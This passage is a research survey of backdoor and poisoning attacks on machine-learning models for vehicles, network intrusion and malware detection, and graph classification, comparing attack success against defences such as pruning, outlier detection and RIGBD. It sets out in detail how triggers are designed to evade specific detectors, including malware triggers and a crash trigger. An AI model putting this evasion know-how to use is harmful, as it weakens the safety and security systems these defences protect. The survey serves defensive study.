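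The attacker drives the vehicle ahead and can trigger the backdoor by changing speed. Wang and colleagues chose triggers that traffic physics allows, with speeds that vehicles reach in free traffic and gaps that leave room for the vehicle in front. They retrained the controller on 80,000 normal samples and 800 with a trigger. One trigger made the car brake and then accelerate, which brought the traffic jams back. The other made it speed up and crash into the slower vehicle ahead, so that the attacker could claim on the insurance. The crash attack succeeded in all 20 simulations, each with different starting conditions. Without a trigger, the backdoored controller scored 468.2 for keeping traffic moving, and the clean one scored 469.2.

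Three tests failed to separate the triggers from normal data:

- **Distance from normal data:** On a scale that accounts for correlations between speed and spacing, 99% of normal samples scored below 26.98. The two triggers scored 15.48 and 8.8.
- **Spectral Signatures:** The scores of triggered samples fell within the range of normal ones.
- **Activation clustering:** Two clusters fitted the poisoned data about as well as the clean data, with silhouette scores of 0.75 and 0.74.

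Having only three inputs did not help these detectors, and physical limits may have helped the attacker. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples sufficient to model a trigger depends on how widely quantities such as reaction time can vary, not on the complexity of the traffic system. As the system grows, the controller needs more normal data, but the attacker can keep using the same number of poisoned samples, so the poisoning rate falls.

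But a defender who looks at the controller's action as well as the traffic can see that the crash trigger breaks an obvious rule. In the typical case, the car travels at 4.02 m/s, 2.36 metres behind a vehicle doing 1.99 m/s. At those speeds it would hit the vehicle in about 1.2 seconds, yet the backdoored controller accelerates. That action is abnormal in this situation, even though each number is normal by itself. A safety rule could block the action at run time or flag the altered samples in the training data.

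Such a rule would also make it practical to search the finished model. With 100 values for each of the three inputs, there are a million situations, and a defender could quickly run the controller on all of them. Any situation in which it accelerates towards a close, slower vehicle would be a fault that needs fixing, whether or not someone planted it. This avoids the problem of natural backdoors in tables, where no rule defines the correct prediction. Wang and colleagues did not try the search, and it would become impractical in their two-lane version, where the controller observes the positions and speeds of five vehicles. Those ten inputs, with 100 values each, give 10²⁰ situations.

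The congestion trigger would be harder to find this way because unnecessary braking breaks no simple safety rule. The trigger makes the car brake at 2.1 m/s² with more than 13 metres of free road ahead, where a clean controller would accelerate gently.

### Attacks on complete driving systems

Recent attacks target the car's driving decisions as well as its forecasts. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in simulated driving agents that use 259 numbers about their surroundings to choose how to steer and accelerate. Their triggers involve two vehicles, for example one passing on each side at the same time. The attacker writes the manoeuvre as formal conditions, such as each vehicle reaching a certain area within a certain time. A program then varies the starting positions and speeds of simulated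 cars until they meet the conditions. The result looks like normal traffic because the simulated cars follow ordinary driving rules.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the simultaneous pass made the agent swerve left and fail every trip. At first, agents also reacted when only one car passed, which a tester could easily have discovered, so the attackers added recordings of similar manoeuvres with the correct response. This reduced failures during near-miss manoeuvres from 100% to zero on the easiest roads and to 11% on the hardest.

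Chen and colleagues tried smoothing the agent's recorded actions. This reduced the failure rate with the trigger from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the target output was sudden braking, but it prevented no failures when the target was a left turn. In tests by Messaoud and colleagues, the off-road check caught curves but not braking. Combining smoothing with the off-road check might therefore work better than either alone, although nobody has tested them together on one system. Limiting the training updates and adding noise to them did not prevent any crashes.

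A safety filter did not stop the attack either. One agent learned only from recordings with a low safety cost, but the attacker had kept the poisoned recordings safe enough to pass. With the trigger present, this agent failed on 71% to 92% of its trips, compared with 23% to 44% for the same kind of agent trained on clean data.

Long road tests might expose such a backdoor by accident. In American traffic data from 2005 and 2006, one trigger, the simultaneous pass, made up 0.13% of all passing events. If that rate holds elsewhere, a test car would need about 3,500 passing events for a 99% chance of encountering it. The other two triggers were rarer, at 0.10% and 0.065%, and an attacker could choose an even rarer one. The tester would also have to recognise that a single unexplained swerve was not an ordinary error.

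*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which predicts the next few frames of video from a car's cameras. The attacker adds a rider to four frames of a real clip and leaves the following four unchanged, so the rider disappears. The model learns to predict a clear road when it sees such a rider, and the car may plan as if the road were clear. The later frames are genuine, so checking them alone would reveal nothing. A defender could instead track each object from frame to frame, because a real rider cannot vanish from an open road. The check would have to allow for riders who leave the picture or pass behind a lorry, so an attacker could time the disappearance to look like one of these cases.

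### Braking breaks no rule

A constraint check catches an attack only when the attack breaks a rule the defender thought to check. Such checks can catch curves that leave the road, acceleration towards a slower car and riders who vanish. They miss braking within a car's physical limits, although a car that brakes for no reason can cause a collision behind it. The defender could add a rule that a car must have a reason to brake, but enforcing it would require a model of good driving reliable enough to judge the trajectory predictor.

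Checks that use a map also depend on where the map comes from. Some newer cars build one from camera images as they drive, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that errors in such a map can affect both trajectory prediction and planning. The attacks in that paper happen at run time and don't use a backdoor. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) plants backdoors in a closely related kind of model, which finds lane markings in camera images. If an attacker controls the model that builds the map, an off-road check may approve the wrong path.

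*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors* describes a defence that needs no rules about driving. The defence measures how much attention the predictor gives each nearby vehicle and removes any with an unusually high weight before the predictor makes its forecast. The study covers two predictors and two datasets, with poisoning rates as low as 5%, and reports that the defence neutralises the triggers without reducing accuracy on clean data. The defence would suit the composite trigger, where a vehicle behind the target has far more influence than it should. But a car braking hard directly in front should also get a high weight, and removing it could be dangerous. An adaptive attacker might also spread the trigger over several vehicles so that none stands out.

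## Network traffic and malware classifiers

Classifiers that detect network attacks and malware also take tabular data as input, but each row describes traffic or a program that has to work. Packets must follow a protocol, and a program must still run after an attacker alters it. The attacker changes packets or files, and software then calculates the features from them, so one change often alters several features. For example, making one packet longer changes both the total number of bytes and the mean packet length, and a row in which these values are inconsistent cannot describe real traffic. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) calls poisoning such data "often remarkably difficult", but its clean-label attack works at poisoning rates as low as 0.1%.

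Attackers have even less freedom when they modify programs. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) used EMBER, a public dataset that describes 1.1 million Windows programs with 2,351 features each. Most of these features come from hashing, which sorts items such as text strings into numbered groups in a way that is hard to reverse, so an attacker cannot easily choose their values. Excluding the hashed features left 35, some of which depend on one another. For example, adding a writable section to a file also increases its total number of sections. After the researchers dropped such features, they could set 17 freely.

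The researchers wrote a tool that sets these 17 features in real files and ran some of the altered programs in an isolated test environment. All the harmless programs kept their harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still worked as malware. Practical constraints therefore limited the attacker to 17 of the 2,351 features and made some of the malware unusable, but the attacker could still use the rest.

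### A trigger in the time-to-live field

Network data can be much easier for a person to read. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) studied models that classify flows as attacks or normal traffic. A flow is the series of packets that two computers exchange in one connection. Each flow has a few dozen named features, such as its duration and number of packets. The study used two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, each with more than two million flows.

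The trigger uses the time-to-live (TTL) value, a number in every packet that stops it from looping forever. All packets in a normal flow should have the same TTL. The attacker raises or lowers the first packet's TTL by one, which gives the flow's TTL a small standard deviation instead of zero. Without the trigger, only seven flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017 had a varying TTL.

Bachl and colleagues planted this backdoor in a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On both the UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017 datasets, the trigger worked on at least 99.8% of attack flows. Accuracy on ordinary flows was about 99% on UNSW-NB15 and above 99.6% on CIC-IDS-2017.

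A partial dependence plot can reveal this backdoor. It shows how a model's average output changes when a defender sets one feature to the same value in every sample. For feature *i* and value *w*,

PDP*ᵢ*(*w*) = average of *f*(*x* with feature *i* set to *w*)

where *f* is the model and the average runs over all samples *x*. The defender repeats this for many values of *w* and draws the results as a curve. In this case, an output of 1 means "attack". A network expert would expect the standard deviation of the TTL to have almost no effect, but the curve for the backdoored network dropped sharply at certain low values. The defender needs fine steps to see the drop. If one packet in ten differs by one, the standard deviation is about 0.3, so a plot that tested only whole numbers could miss it.

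This works because the features have names and an expert knows what effect each should have. A similar plot for one pixel of a photograph would be hard to interpret because nobody knows how that pixel should affect the output.

The plots also revealed a natural backdoor. The mean TTL strongly influenced the predictions, although it should be a poor indicator of whether traffic is an attack, because attack traffic and normal traffic had different TTL values in both datasets. An attacker could exploit this difference as easily as a planted trigger. The defender doesn't have to decide whether the effect is natural or planted, as he would with elevation in the forest table, because he has no good reason to keep it in either case. Bachl and colleagues recommend leaving out features that the model doesn't need, and their backdoor would be impossible in a model without TTL features.

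A partial dependence plot can mislead when features depend on one another. For example, a flow whose highest and lowest TTL are equal cannot have a TTL standard deviation of 0.3, so the model's output for such a flow may be meaningless. Bachl and colleagues therefore also drew accumulated local effects plots, which estimate the effect of a small change using only flows whose real value is close to *w*, in this case the ten closest. In UNSW-NB15, only seven clean flows have a varying TTL, so the ten closest would have to include some with a constant TTL.

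Both kinds of plot examine one feature at a time. If a trigger combines three ordinary values that have little effect separately, all three curves may look normal. A defender could plot combinations instead, but 40 features form 9,880 sets of three, too many for a person to inspect.

### Pruning trees and pruning networks

Bachl and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by pruning the neural network, which had five layers of 512 neurons. They pruned the least active neurons in all layers, only the last layer, or only the first layer. None of these versions removed the backdoor, and heavy pruning reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic.

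None of the possible reasons tested, including the small number of attacks in the data, explained why Fine-Pruning failed. The activity of many neurons was partly correlated with the trigger, which suggests that most neurons handled both normal traffic and the backdoor. Fine-Pruning assumes that different neurons handle each.

Retraining on clean data lowered the backdoor's success only slightly and took more computation than training a new model. Combining the two methods had a noticeable effect only when the researchers pruned the first layer, and mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. They think this was because their trigger was so simple. Fine-Pruning worked better for Pleiter and colleagues against a one-column trigger in the forest table, so the result may depend on the network as well as the data.

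Pruning worked much better on the random forest. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the classification. Bachl and colleagues ran clean flows through the trees and removed the leaves that these flows used least. In the most refined version, they removed only leaves that classify traffic as normal, since an attacker wants his traffic to pass as normal. When two leaves were used equally often, they removed the shallower one, because a simple trigger needs few tests. Christiano and colleagues' theoretical defence for decision trees instead flags unusually deep leaves, but it assumes that the trigger is one complete random input.

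On UNSW-NB15, removing enough leaves reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. Accuracy on ordinary flows was still above 99% with 90% of the leaves removed. The method also worked with only 1% of the clean flows set aside for it.

After pruning, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time on CIC-IDS-2017. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to the clean flows with a varying TTL, which use some of the same leaves as the trigger. Only about one flow in 2,400 is like this. If so few flows can protect part of the backdoor, pruning would probably fail against an in-range trigger made of common values.

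### Following active paths through a network

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes a similar backdoor from a neural network by looking for the feature responsible. The network's units output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive, so some units are switched off for any given flow. An active path is a chain of weights that connects a feature to the output through units that are switched on.

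With the inactive units removed, the rest of the network is a simple weighted sum for that flow. Each feature *x*ⱼ has a slope βⱼ, and its contribution to the output is

φⱼ = βⱼ · *x*ⱼ

The method uses these contributions in five steps:

1. Calculate the contributions of all features for every flow that the model classifies as normal.
2. Compress the contributions into fewer dimensions and group similar flows with HDBSCAN, a method that looks for dense clusters.
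3. Compare the average contributions in each cluster with those in the largest cluster, and have an expert inspect the features that differ most.
4. If a feature looks suspicious, find the active paths that each cluster uses more than 50 times.
5. Delete the weights that lead from the suspicious feature into the first hidden layer along the suspicious cluster's paths.

The method needs no retraining. Høyheim and colleagues tested it on a neural network with 121 input features, trained on about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company. They put a trigger in 1% of the flows. Half of these were attacks, which they relabelled as normal. One trigger set a flow's highest TTL to 66, and the other also set its lowest TTL to 61. In each test, the flows formed two clusters, and the features that differed most between the clusters were the ones they had altered.

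| Trigger | Attack flows tested | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest TTL | Without trigger | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Highest TTL | With trigger | 5.2% | 90.9% |
| Highest and lowest TTL | Without trigger | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Highest and lowest TTL | With trigger | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Removal therefore did almost no harm, but these triggers were easy to find. In the clean data, each flow's highest TTL was always between 62 and 64, so counting the values in that column would reveal thousands of flows with 66. The method has not been tested on a trigger made of normal values, which counting the values in each column would miss.

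The clusters were already less clear when the trigger used two features instead of one. Only three of 3,236 triggered flows ended up in the main cluster with the one-feature trigger, compared with 430 of 3,573 (12%) with the two-feature trigger. Høyheim and colleagues warn that the method may be less robust against triggers that use several features.

The defender also needs data that contain the trigger, so the method does not help someone who has only the finished model and clean samples. It cannot distinguish a backdoor from a strong accidental correlation, which is why step 3 needs an expert. Høyheim and colleagues tested it on one dataset with backdoors they had planted themselves, and they did not compare it with other defences or test it against an adaptive attacker.

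### Malware triggers copied from genuine programs

Malware classifiers are harder to inspect by eye because each file has thousands of features. They are easy to poison because security companies train them on files from public platforms. An attacker can upload files to these platforms but cannot choose their labels, so Severi and colleagues used a clean-label attack. They added the trigger to harmless programs in the training data, and later to malware they wanted the model to accept.

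The attack uses SHAP, which estimates how much each feature pushes a model's prediction towards one class, to choose the trigger. One version takes the most influential features and gives each its rarest value. After three or four features, no genuine program has the same combination. The other version, called Combined, starts with a feature and value typical of harmless programs, keeps only the programs that have that value, and repeats the search among them. The resulting trigger is in-range, and hundreds or thousands of genuine programs can share it, even when it uses 32 features.

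When the attacker could choose any features, eight were enough for a strong attack on LightGBM, a model built from decision trees. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the best version of the attack made the model accept more than 97% of the malware it had previously caught. The attack was weaker when limited to the 17 features that can be edited in real files. The version with rare values then succeeded on 41% of triggered malware, and Combined, the version that was hardest to detect, succeeded on 17%.

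Severi and colleagues then tried three methods of finding the 6,000 poisoned programs among about 300,000 programs labelled harmless. They gave each method only the 32 most important features. The table shows how many poisoned and clean programs each method removed from the LightGBM training data.

| Detector | Rare values: poisoned / clean removed | Combined: poisoned / clean removed |
|---|---|---|
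| Isolation Forest | 6,000 / 11,184 | 204 / 8,927 |
| HDBSCAN clustering | 3,825 / 102,251 | 1,607 / 115,282 |
| Spectral Signatures | 962 / 45,000 | 328 / 45,000 |

Isolation Forest found every program with rare values but did little better than chance against Combined. Removing the same number of programs at random would have removed about 180 of the poisoned ones. Spectral Signatures did poorly against both attacks. It removed 15% of the programs, and a random 15% would have included about 900 poisoned ones. The researchers applied it to the features themselves rather than to a network's latent representations, which the original version uses.

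The Isolation Forest result is unusually good evidence that fewer features can help a defender. When Severi and colleagues ran the detector on all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned programs. When they ran it on the same files with only 32 features, it found 100%, so the improvement came from the smaller set of features. But the defender has to keep the right 32, and Severi and colleagues assumed the defender knows that the attacker will use the most important features.

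### Rare values in a mostly empty space

An attacker can avoid the important features. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) argues that malware data are vulnerable because they are sparse, meaning that most possible values and combinations are rare or never occur. For example, the number of writable sections is small in most programs but very large in a few. Android apps have yes-or-no features, such as whether an app contains a certain component, and nearly all of them are "no". The average app has only 41 features present, although the reduced dataset has 1,507 and the original has more than two million.

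In a crowded part of the data, a model cannot learn the attacker's rule without making mistakes on many genuine files. In an empty part, it can learn the rule at almost no cost. Tian and colleagues measure how concentrated a feature is with the variation ratio:

variation ratio = 1 − (samples in the most common group of values / all samples)

The attackers divide the range of each numerical feature into five groups and choose the features whose samples are most concentrated, with nearly all of them in one group. To form the trigger, they set each chosen feature to a value from the group with the fewest samples, ignoring empty groups. They add the trigger to harmless programs that look unlike other harmless programs, so that the model has to rely on the trigger to classify them correctly.

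This attack needs very few poisoned programs. With 30 of them, or 0.01% of the harmless programs in EMBER, a four-feature trigger reduced a neural network's accuracy on triggered malware to 0.2%. When the earlier SHAP methods chose the triggers for the same 30 programs, accuracy was 49% to 60%. In one test with a 16-feature trigger, a single poisoned program reduced accuracy to zero.

The trigger had no effect on a clean model, so poisoning created the backdoor rather than strengthening a natural one. The four-feature Combined trigger, however, was partly natural, since it reduced a clean network's accuracy on malware to 44%.

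The attack still worked under practical constraints. With 16 editable features, 30 poisoned Windows programs or 100 poisoned Android apps reduced accuracy on triggered malware to below 0.1%. The Windows trigger included 65 writable sections and a timestamp corresponding to November 2049. Tian and colleagues used only values that occur in real harmless programs, so a check of valid ranges would accept that date, though a person might find it absurd.

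They tested eight defences on these models. The next table shows the four that look for poisoned files, triggers or backdoored models.

| Detector | Windows programs | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Found 0 of 30 poisoned files | Found 0 of 100 |
| Activation clustering | Found 2 of 30, with 39,343 false alarms | Found 0 of 100 |
| Neural Cleanse | Found none of the 16 trigger features | Found none of the 16 |
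| MNTD | AUC of 0.84 | AUC of 0.53 |

Neural Cleanse found combinations of 37 features for Windows and four for Android that controlled the models, but they had nothing in common with the planted triggers. The other four defences try to make a model resistant to backdoors or repair it. The most effective, which limits training updates and adds noise to them, restored accuracy on triggered malware to more than 90%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary Windows files from 99% to 86%.

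MNTD trains a classifier on examples of clean and backdoored models, and its success depended on how many features the attacker could edit. Tian and colleagues explain that its training examples could cover the 35 editable Windows features but not the more than 900 Android ones. There are about four billion ways to choose 16 features from 35, and about 10^34 ways to choose 16 from 900. Here, having fewer editable features does seem to help model inspection, although the Windows and Android data also differ in other ways.

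### Reducing the number of possible values

Tian and colleagues then made the data less sparse. For each Windows feature, they replaced extreme values with a limit, divided very long ranges into 100 groups, and merged any group containing less than 8% of the samples into a neighbouring group. The programs and features stayed the same, but each feature had far fewer possible values.

Compressing the data made the attack much harder, even though the attacker knew about the compression and designed the trigger for it. Thirty poisoned programs, which had previously cut accuracy on triggered malware to nearly zero, no longer had much effect. With 2,000, accuracy fell to 41%. Accuracy on ordinary files fell only from 99.3% to 99.2%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%.

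Compression also improved some detectors. Neural Cleanse now recovered six of the 16 trigger features, along with three wrong ones. When the researchers retrained the model on malware carrying these nine features, it detected 97% of malware containing the trigger. Isolation Forest found 1,862 of the 2,000 poisoned programs, but it also flagged more than two thirds of the clean ones.

The Android features already had only two values, so Tian and colleagues could only delete the rare ones. They tried five cut-offs, which left between 968 and 78 features. The mildest cut-off generally gave the best balance of accuracy and resistance to the attack, but 300 poisoned apps still reduced accuracy on triggered malware to 4%. Reducing 968 features to 78 brought no further benefit. Together with the Windows result, this suggests that the number of columns matters less than whether the data contain rare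 values or combinations that an attacker can use as a trigger. Pichler and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, since it depends on the number of possible samples, not the number of columns.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company that buys a malware classifier may not have the training data to inspect. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024; presented at NDSS in 2025) describes a two-stage method for repairing such a model with a small set of clean files.

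In the first stage, the defender trains a new network on the clean files while forcing the average and spread of its internal values to match those of the suspect model. The method treats the weights that receive the largest updates as likely parts of a backdoor. In the second stage, the defender adds random noise to the suspect model and retrains it on the clean files. In alternate rounds, the method reverses the updates to the suspicious weights, so that they move away from their old role instead of recovering it.

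Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on the Combined trigger in EMBER and on Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack on Android classifiers that protects only one family of malware. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 5% and used clean files equal to 10% of the training data.

| Attack | Attack success before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Combined trigger, Windows | 99% → 15–18% | 99% → 96–97% |
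| Jigsaw Puzzle, Android | 83–100% → 1–13% | 99% → 97% |

Five simpler retraining methods left the success rate of the SHAP-based Windows attack at 99% or more. Some of them removed Jigsaw Puzzle, but mainly at higher poisoning rates. A backdoor that is harder to detect can therefore be easier to remove, since MNTD's AUC is below 0.56 for Jigsaw Puzzle and up to 0.92 for the SHAP-based attack. On the Android data, PBP also worked with fewer than 1,000 clean files.

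In the Windows tests, Nguyen and colleagues found that a clean model also accepted almost 90% of malware with this trigger, because SHAP had selected values that already look harmless. Most of the attack's measured success therefore came from a natural backdoor. PBP reduced the success rate to about 15%, making the model more resistant to the trigger than the clean model was.

PBP raised the error rate on ordinary Windows files from about 1% to 3.5%, mostly because the model flagged more harmless programs as malware. False alarms on customers' software are expensive for a security company. Further training recovered some of the accuracy on the Android data. PBP also doesn't reveal whether a model had a backdoor, so a cautious buyer might accept the extra errors to clean a model that never had one. The tests did not include a backdoor designed to survive PBP.

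### One defence on both kinds of data

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested the same defence on traffic and malware. Its traffic data had about 1,100 features, compared with 121 for Høyheim and colleagues and a few dozen for Bachl and colleagues. Network traffic is not inherently low-dimensional, because the number of features depends on how analysts summarise it. The TTL backdoor was easy to see because the data was readable, and a table with 1,100 columns is much less readable.

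The defence first uses a decision tree to reduce the data to its most important features, four for traffic and 16 for malware. A clustering method then groups the samples labelled harmless. The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on it together with all the samples labelled malicious. The defender adds the clusters that this model predicts best, retrains, and repeats the process until 80% of the clusters are included, then discards the rest. This requires no trusted clean data, which is expensive in security because experts have to check it.

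The table shows the results for models built from decision trees.

| Data | Poisoning rate | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.5% | 86% | 6% |
| Traffic | 1% | 88% | 0.2% |
| Traffic | 2% | 86% | 0% |
| Malware | 0.5% | 25% | 6% |
| Malware | 1% | 34% | 7% |
| Malware | 2% | 59% | 21% |

The defence removed nearly all of the traffic backdoor but less of the malware one. The false positive rate was at most 0.2% for traffic and about 2% for malware. This fits the idea that a few features describe the relevant part of the traffic data well, while harmless programs are too varied for 16 features to capture. But the attacks and datasets also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of features.

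A stealthier traffic trigger, generated to imitate the dependencies in real traffic, got more poisoned samples past the defence but was less effective as an attack. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could mix important and unimportant features so that the poisoned samples no longer cluster together, though this would probably make the attack less effective. The reduction might be small, judging by Tian and colleagues' Android triggers. Even after poisoning, the features in those triggers were not among the 100 that most strongly indicate a harmless app, so a defence that keeps only the most important features could discard the trigger before it starts to search. Nobody has yet tested the defence against these triggers.

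## Graphs and time series

Malware and traffic classifiers usually judge each program or flow on its own. A graph links its samples, so a defender can also compare each one with its neighbours. Attackers and defenders have contested this comparison over several rounds since 2023, so graphs are a good test of whether a structural rule stays useful once attackers design around it. The readings in a time series are linked in other ways, because each follows from the last and several sensors often measure the same system.

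### Links between unlike nodes

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In PubMed, a dataset that most of the studies below use, the nodes are 19,717 medical papers, each with 500 features, and the links are 44,338 citations. Node classification means predicting a label for each node, such as a paper's subject or whether an account on a social network is malicious. A graph neural network does this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, so a new neighbour can change the prediction.

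An attacker can plant a backdoor by attaching a trigger, typically three new nodes, to some of the training nodes and labelling those training nodes as the target class. On a social network, the attacker could create three fake accounts and link them to a user.

Most real graphs show homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Researchers often measure likeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, found that early triggers broke this pattern because the new nodes did not resemble the nodes they were attached to. One early attack, SBA, used randomly generated triggers, and another, GTA, trained a generator to design a trigger for each node.

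On OGB-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers, the GTA attack succeeded on 94.8% of triggered nodes after poisoning 2,400 nodes. Dai and colleagues used a simple defence, removing the 10% of links with the lowest cosine similarity, which cut the success rate to 1.4%. Accuracy on clean nodes fell only from 65.6% to 64.5%. Like the off-road check for vehicle paths, this pruning requires no knowledge of the trigger.

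Their own attack, UGBA, made similarity part of the generator's training. For every link in the trigger, the generator pays a penalty of

max(0, *T* − similarity)

where *T* is a threshold the attacker chooses. On PubMed, with only 40 poisoned nodes, UGBA succeeded on 92.3% of triggered nodes without a defence and 92.9% after pruning. GTA fell from 86.6% to 28.1% in the same test. The threshold had to be above 0.8 on OGB-arxiv but only above 0.2 on PubMed, because genuine links in PubMed connect less similar papers. Stronger homophily therefore restricted the attacker more, but not enough to stop the attack.

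### From outlier detection to dropping links

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers but ignores how large their numbers are, so (1, 2) and (100, 200) have a similarity of 1. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA exploited this by producing nodes with unusually large feature values. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, and removed the 3% of nodes that it reconstructed worst. On PubMed, this reduced the success rates of GTA and UGBA to zero.

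The method also removed many genuine papers. The training graph contained about 15,900 nodes, so 3% was roughly 480, of which at most 120 belonged to triggers. Accuracy hardly changed, but, like Spectral Signatures, the method removes the same share of the data even when nobody has attacked.

Zhang and Dai then designed DPGBA to evade the detector. It trains the trigger generator against a second network that tries to distinguish triggers from genuine nodes. They used only typical genuine nodes to train this second network, because the generator could otherwise evade it by imitating outliers. The resulting triggers look normal, much like an in-range trigger in a table, but models learn them less easily, so DPGBA also makes the model's internal representations of poisoned nodes resemble one another and those of the target class. On PubMed, the attack succeeded on 92.6% of triggered nodes without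 a defence and 91.8% with outlier detection.

The next defence ignored what the trigger looked like. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, reasoned that a backdoor should stop working when the link to its trigger disappears. Their method, RIGBD, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect graph and record its prediction for each labelled node.
2. Remove each link with probability ½ and record the predictions again. Repeat this 20 times.
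3. Add up how far each node's predictions move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. Take the label of the node that moved most as the target class. Go down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treat the nodes above that point as poisoned.
5. Train a new model that lowers its confidence in the target class for those nodes.

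In steps 1 and 2, the model predicts from a node's neighbours only, without the node's own features. Removing links at random then leaves the expected average of a clean node's neighbours unchanged, although this average can still vary a lot by chance for nodes with few links.

Random removal also handles triggers with more than one link. Removing links one at a time fails if a second link still connects the trigger to the node. In RIGBD, both links disappear in about a quarter of the rounds, so the chance that they never disappear together in 20 rounds is about 0.3%.

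The next table gives the attack success rates that Zhang and colleagues report for PubMed.

| Attack | No defence | Pruning | Outlier detection | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 93.1% | 28.1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| UGBA | 96.4% | 92.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| DPGBA | 98.6% | 88.6% | 91.3% | 0.03% |

The table follows the history of the field closely, but not all of its results come from one experiment. The pruning results for GTA and UGBA match those of Dai and colleagues to two decimal places, in both accuracy and attack success, so they probably come from that earlier paper, which poisoned 40 nodes in PubMed instead of 160.

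RIGBD can suppress a backdoor without finding every poisoned node. With a weaker setting on OGB-arxiv, it found only about 17% of them, yet the retrained model gave the target output for less than 2% of triggered nodes. When the researchers instead deleted the nodes it had found and trained normally, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time.

Even deleting every trigger from the training data would not fully stop the attack. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, a model trained on clean data predicted the target class for 34.7% of nodes carrying DPGBA's triggers, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among seven classes. A trigger that imitates the neighbours of the target class is therefore partly a natural backdoor, which works without poisoned training data.

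RIGBD has a weakness as a test for whether an attack took place. Some node's prediction always changes the most, so the method treats at least one node as poisoned even in a clean graph.

### A trigger with no links to remove

RIGBD depends on the trigger being attached by a link. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing the features of existing nodes instead of adding nodes or links. It picks the features that contribute most to predictions across the whole graph, then trains a generator to change them to suit each node's neighbourhood. The attacker can exclude sensitive features, such as credit records, that would raise an alarm if they changed.

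*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, 2026) reports that the SPEAR attack succeeded on 92.8% of triggered nodes in PubMed without a defence and 90.0% with the RIGBD defence. RIGBD made no difference on OGB-arxiv.

Pan and Chen returned to homophily, but compared each node with all its neighbours together instead of checking one link at a time. In PubMed, the average cosine similarity between a node's features and its neighbours' combined features was about 0.26 for clean nodes, 0.09 for nodes poisoned by SPEAR and 0.004 for DPGBA's trigger nodes. DPGBA, which learned to evade outlier detection, had therefore lost much of the similarity that UGBA restored.

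Their defence, CoGBD, trains a network to reconstruct node and neighbourhood features and scores each node by

*e* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + α|*m* − *m̂*|² + β|*x* − *m̂*|²

Here *x* is the node's features and *m* is its neighbours' combined features. The hats mark the network's reconstructions, and α and β are weights. A high score can mean that the node or its neighbourhood is unusual, or that the two do not match. The defence treats the top 3% of nodes as suspicious, removes the links of suspected trigger nodes and trains the model to be less confident in the labels of suspected poisoned nodes. It reduced SPEAR's success rate to 7.3% on PubMed and to zero on the other three datasets.

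UGBA succeeded on 2.9% of triggered nodes in OGB-arxiv against Pan and Chen's full method, and on between 43% and 56% when they left out any one of the three terms.

They also prove, under their assumptions, that any effective attack lowers the average similarity of poisoned nodes to their neighbours, but a defender may still be unable to pick out each poisoned node. On Flickr, a graph of linked images, the average similarity was 0.310 for nodes poisoned by SPEAR and 0.320 for clean ones. None of the four attacks in the main tests was designed to evade CoGBD. An attacker could add a penalty for differing from the neighbours, as UGBA did for single links.

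### Disagreement about the earlier defences

In a second reply, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) question whether RIGBD was as strong as it first appeared. They retested it while introducing a rival defence. The table compares three sets of attack success rates on PubMed, with the number of poisoned nodes in brackets.

| Defence | Attack | Zhang and colleagues (160) | Pan and Chen (160) | Yang and colleagues (40) |
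|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | GTA | 0.03% | 40% | 95% |
| Outlier detection | UGBA | 0.01% | 23% | 52% |
| RIGBD | GTA | 0.01% | 2% | 78% |
| RIGBD | UGBA | 0.01% | 12% | 95% |
| RIGBD | DPGBA | 0.03% | 2% | 96% |

The difference in results for outlier detection may come from when the defender uses it. Yang and colleagues ran it only on the training graph, while Zhang and Dai also removed outliers when the model made predictions. If so, much of Zhang and Dai's original result came from inspecting inputs, and a defender who only cleans the training data should expect less protection.

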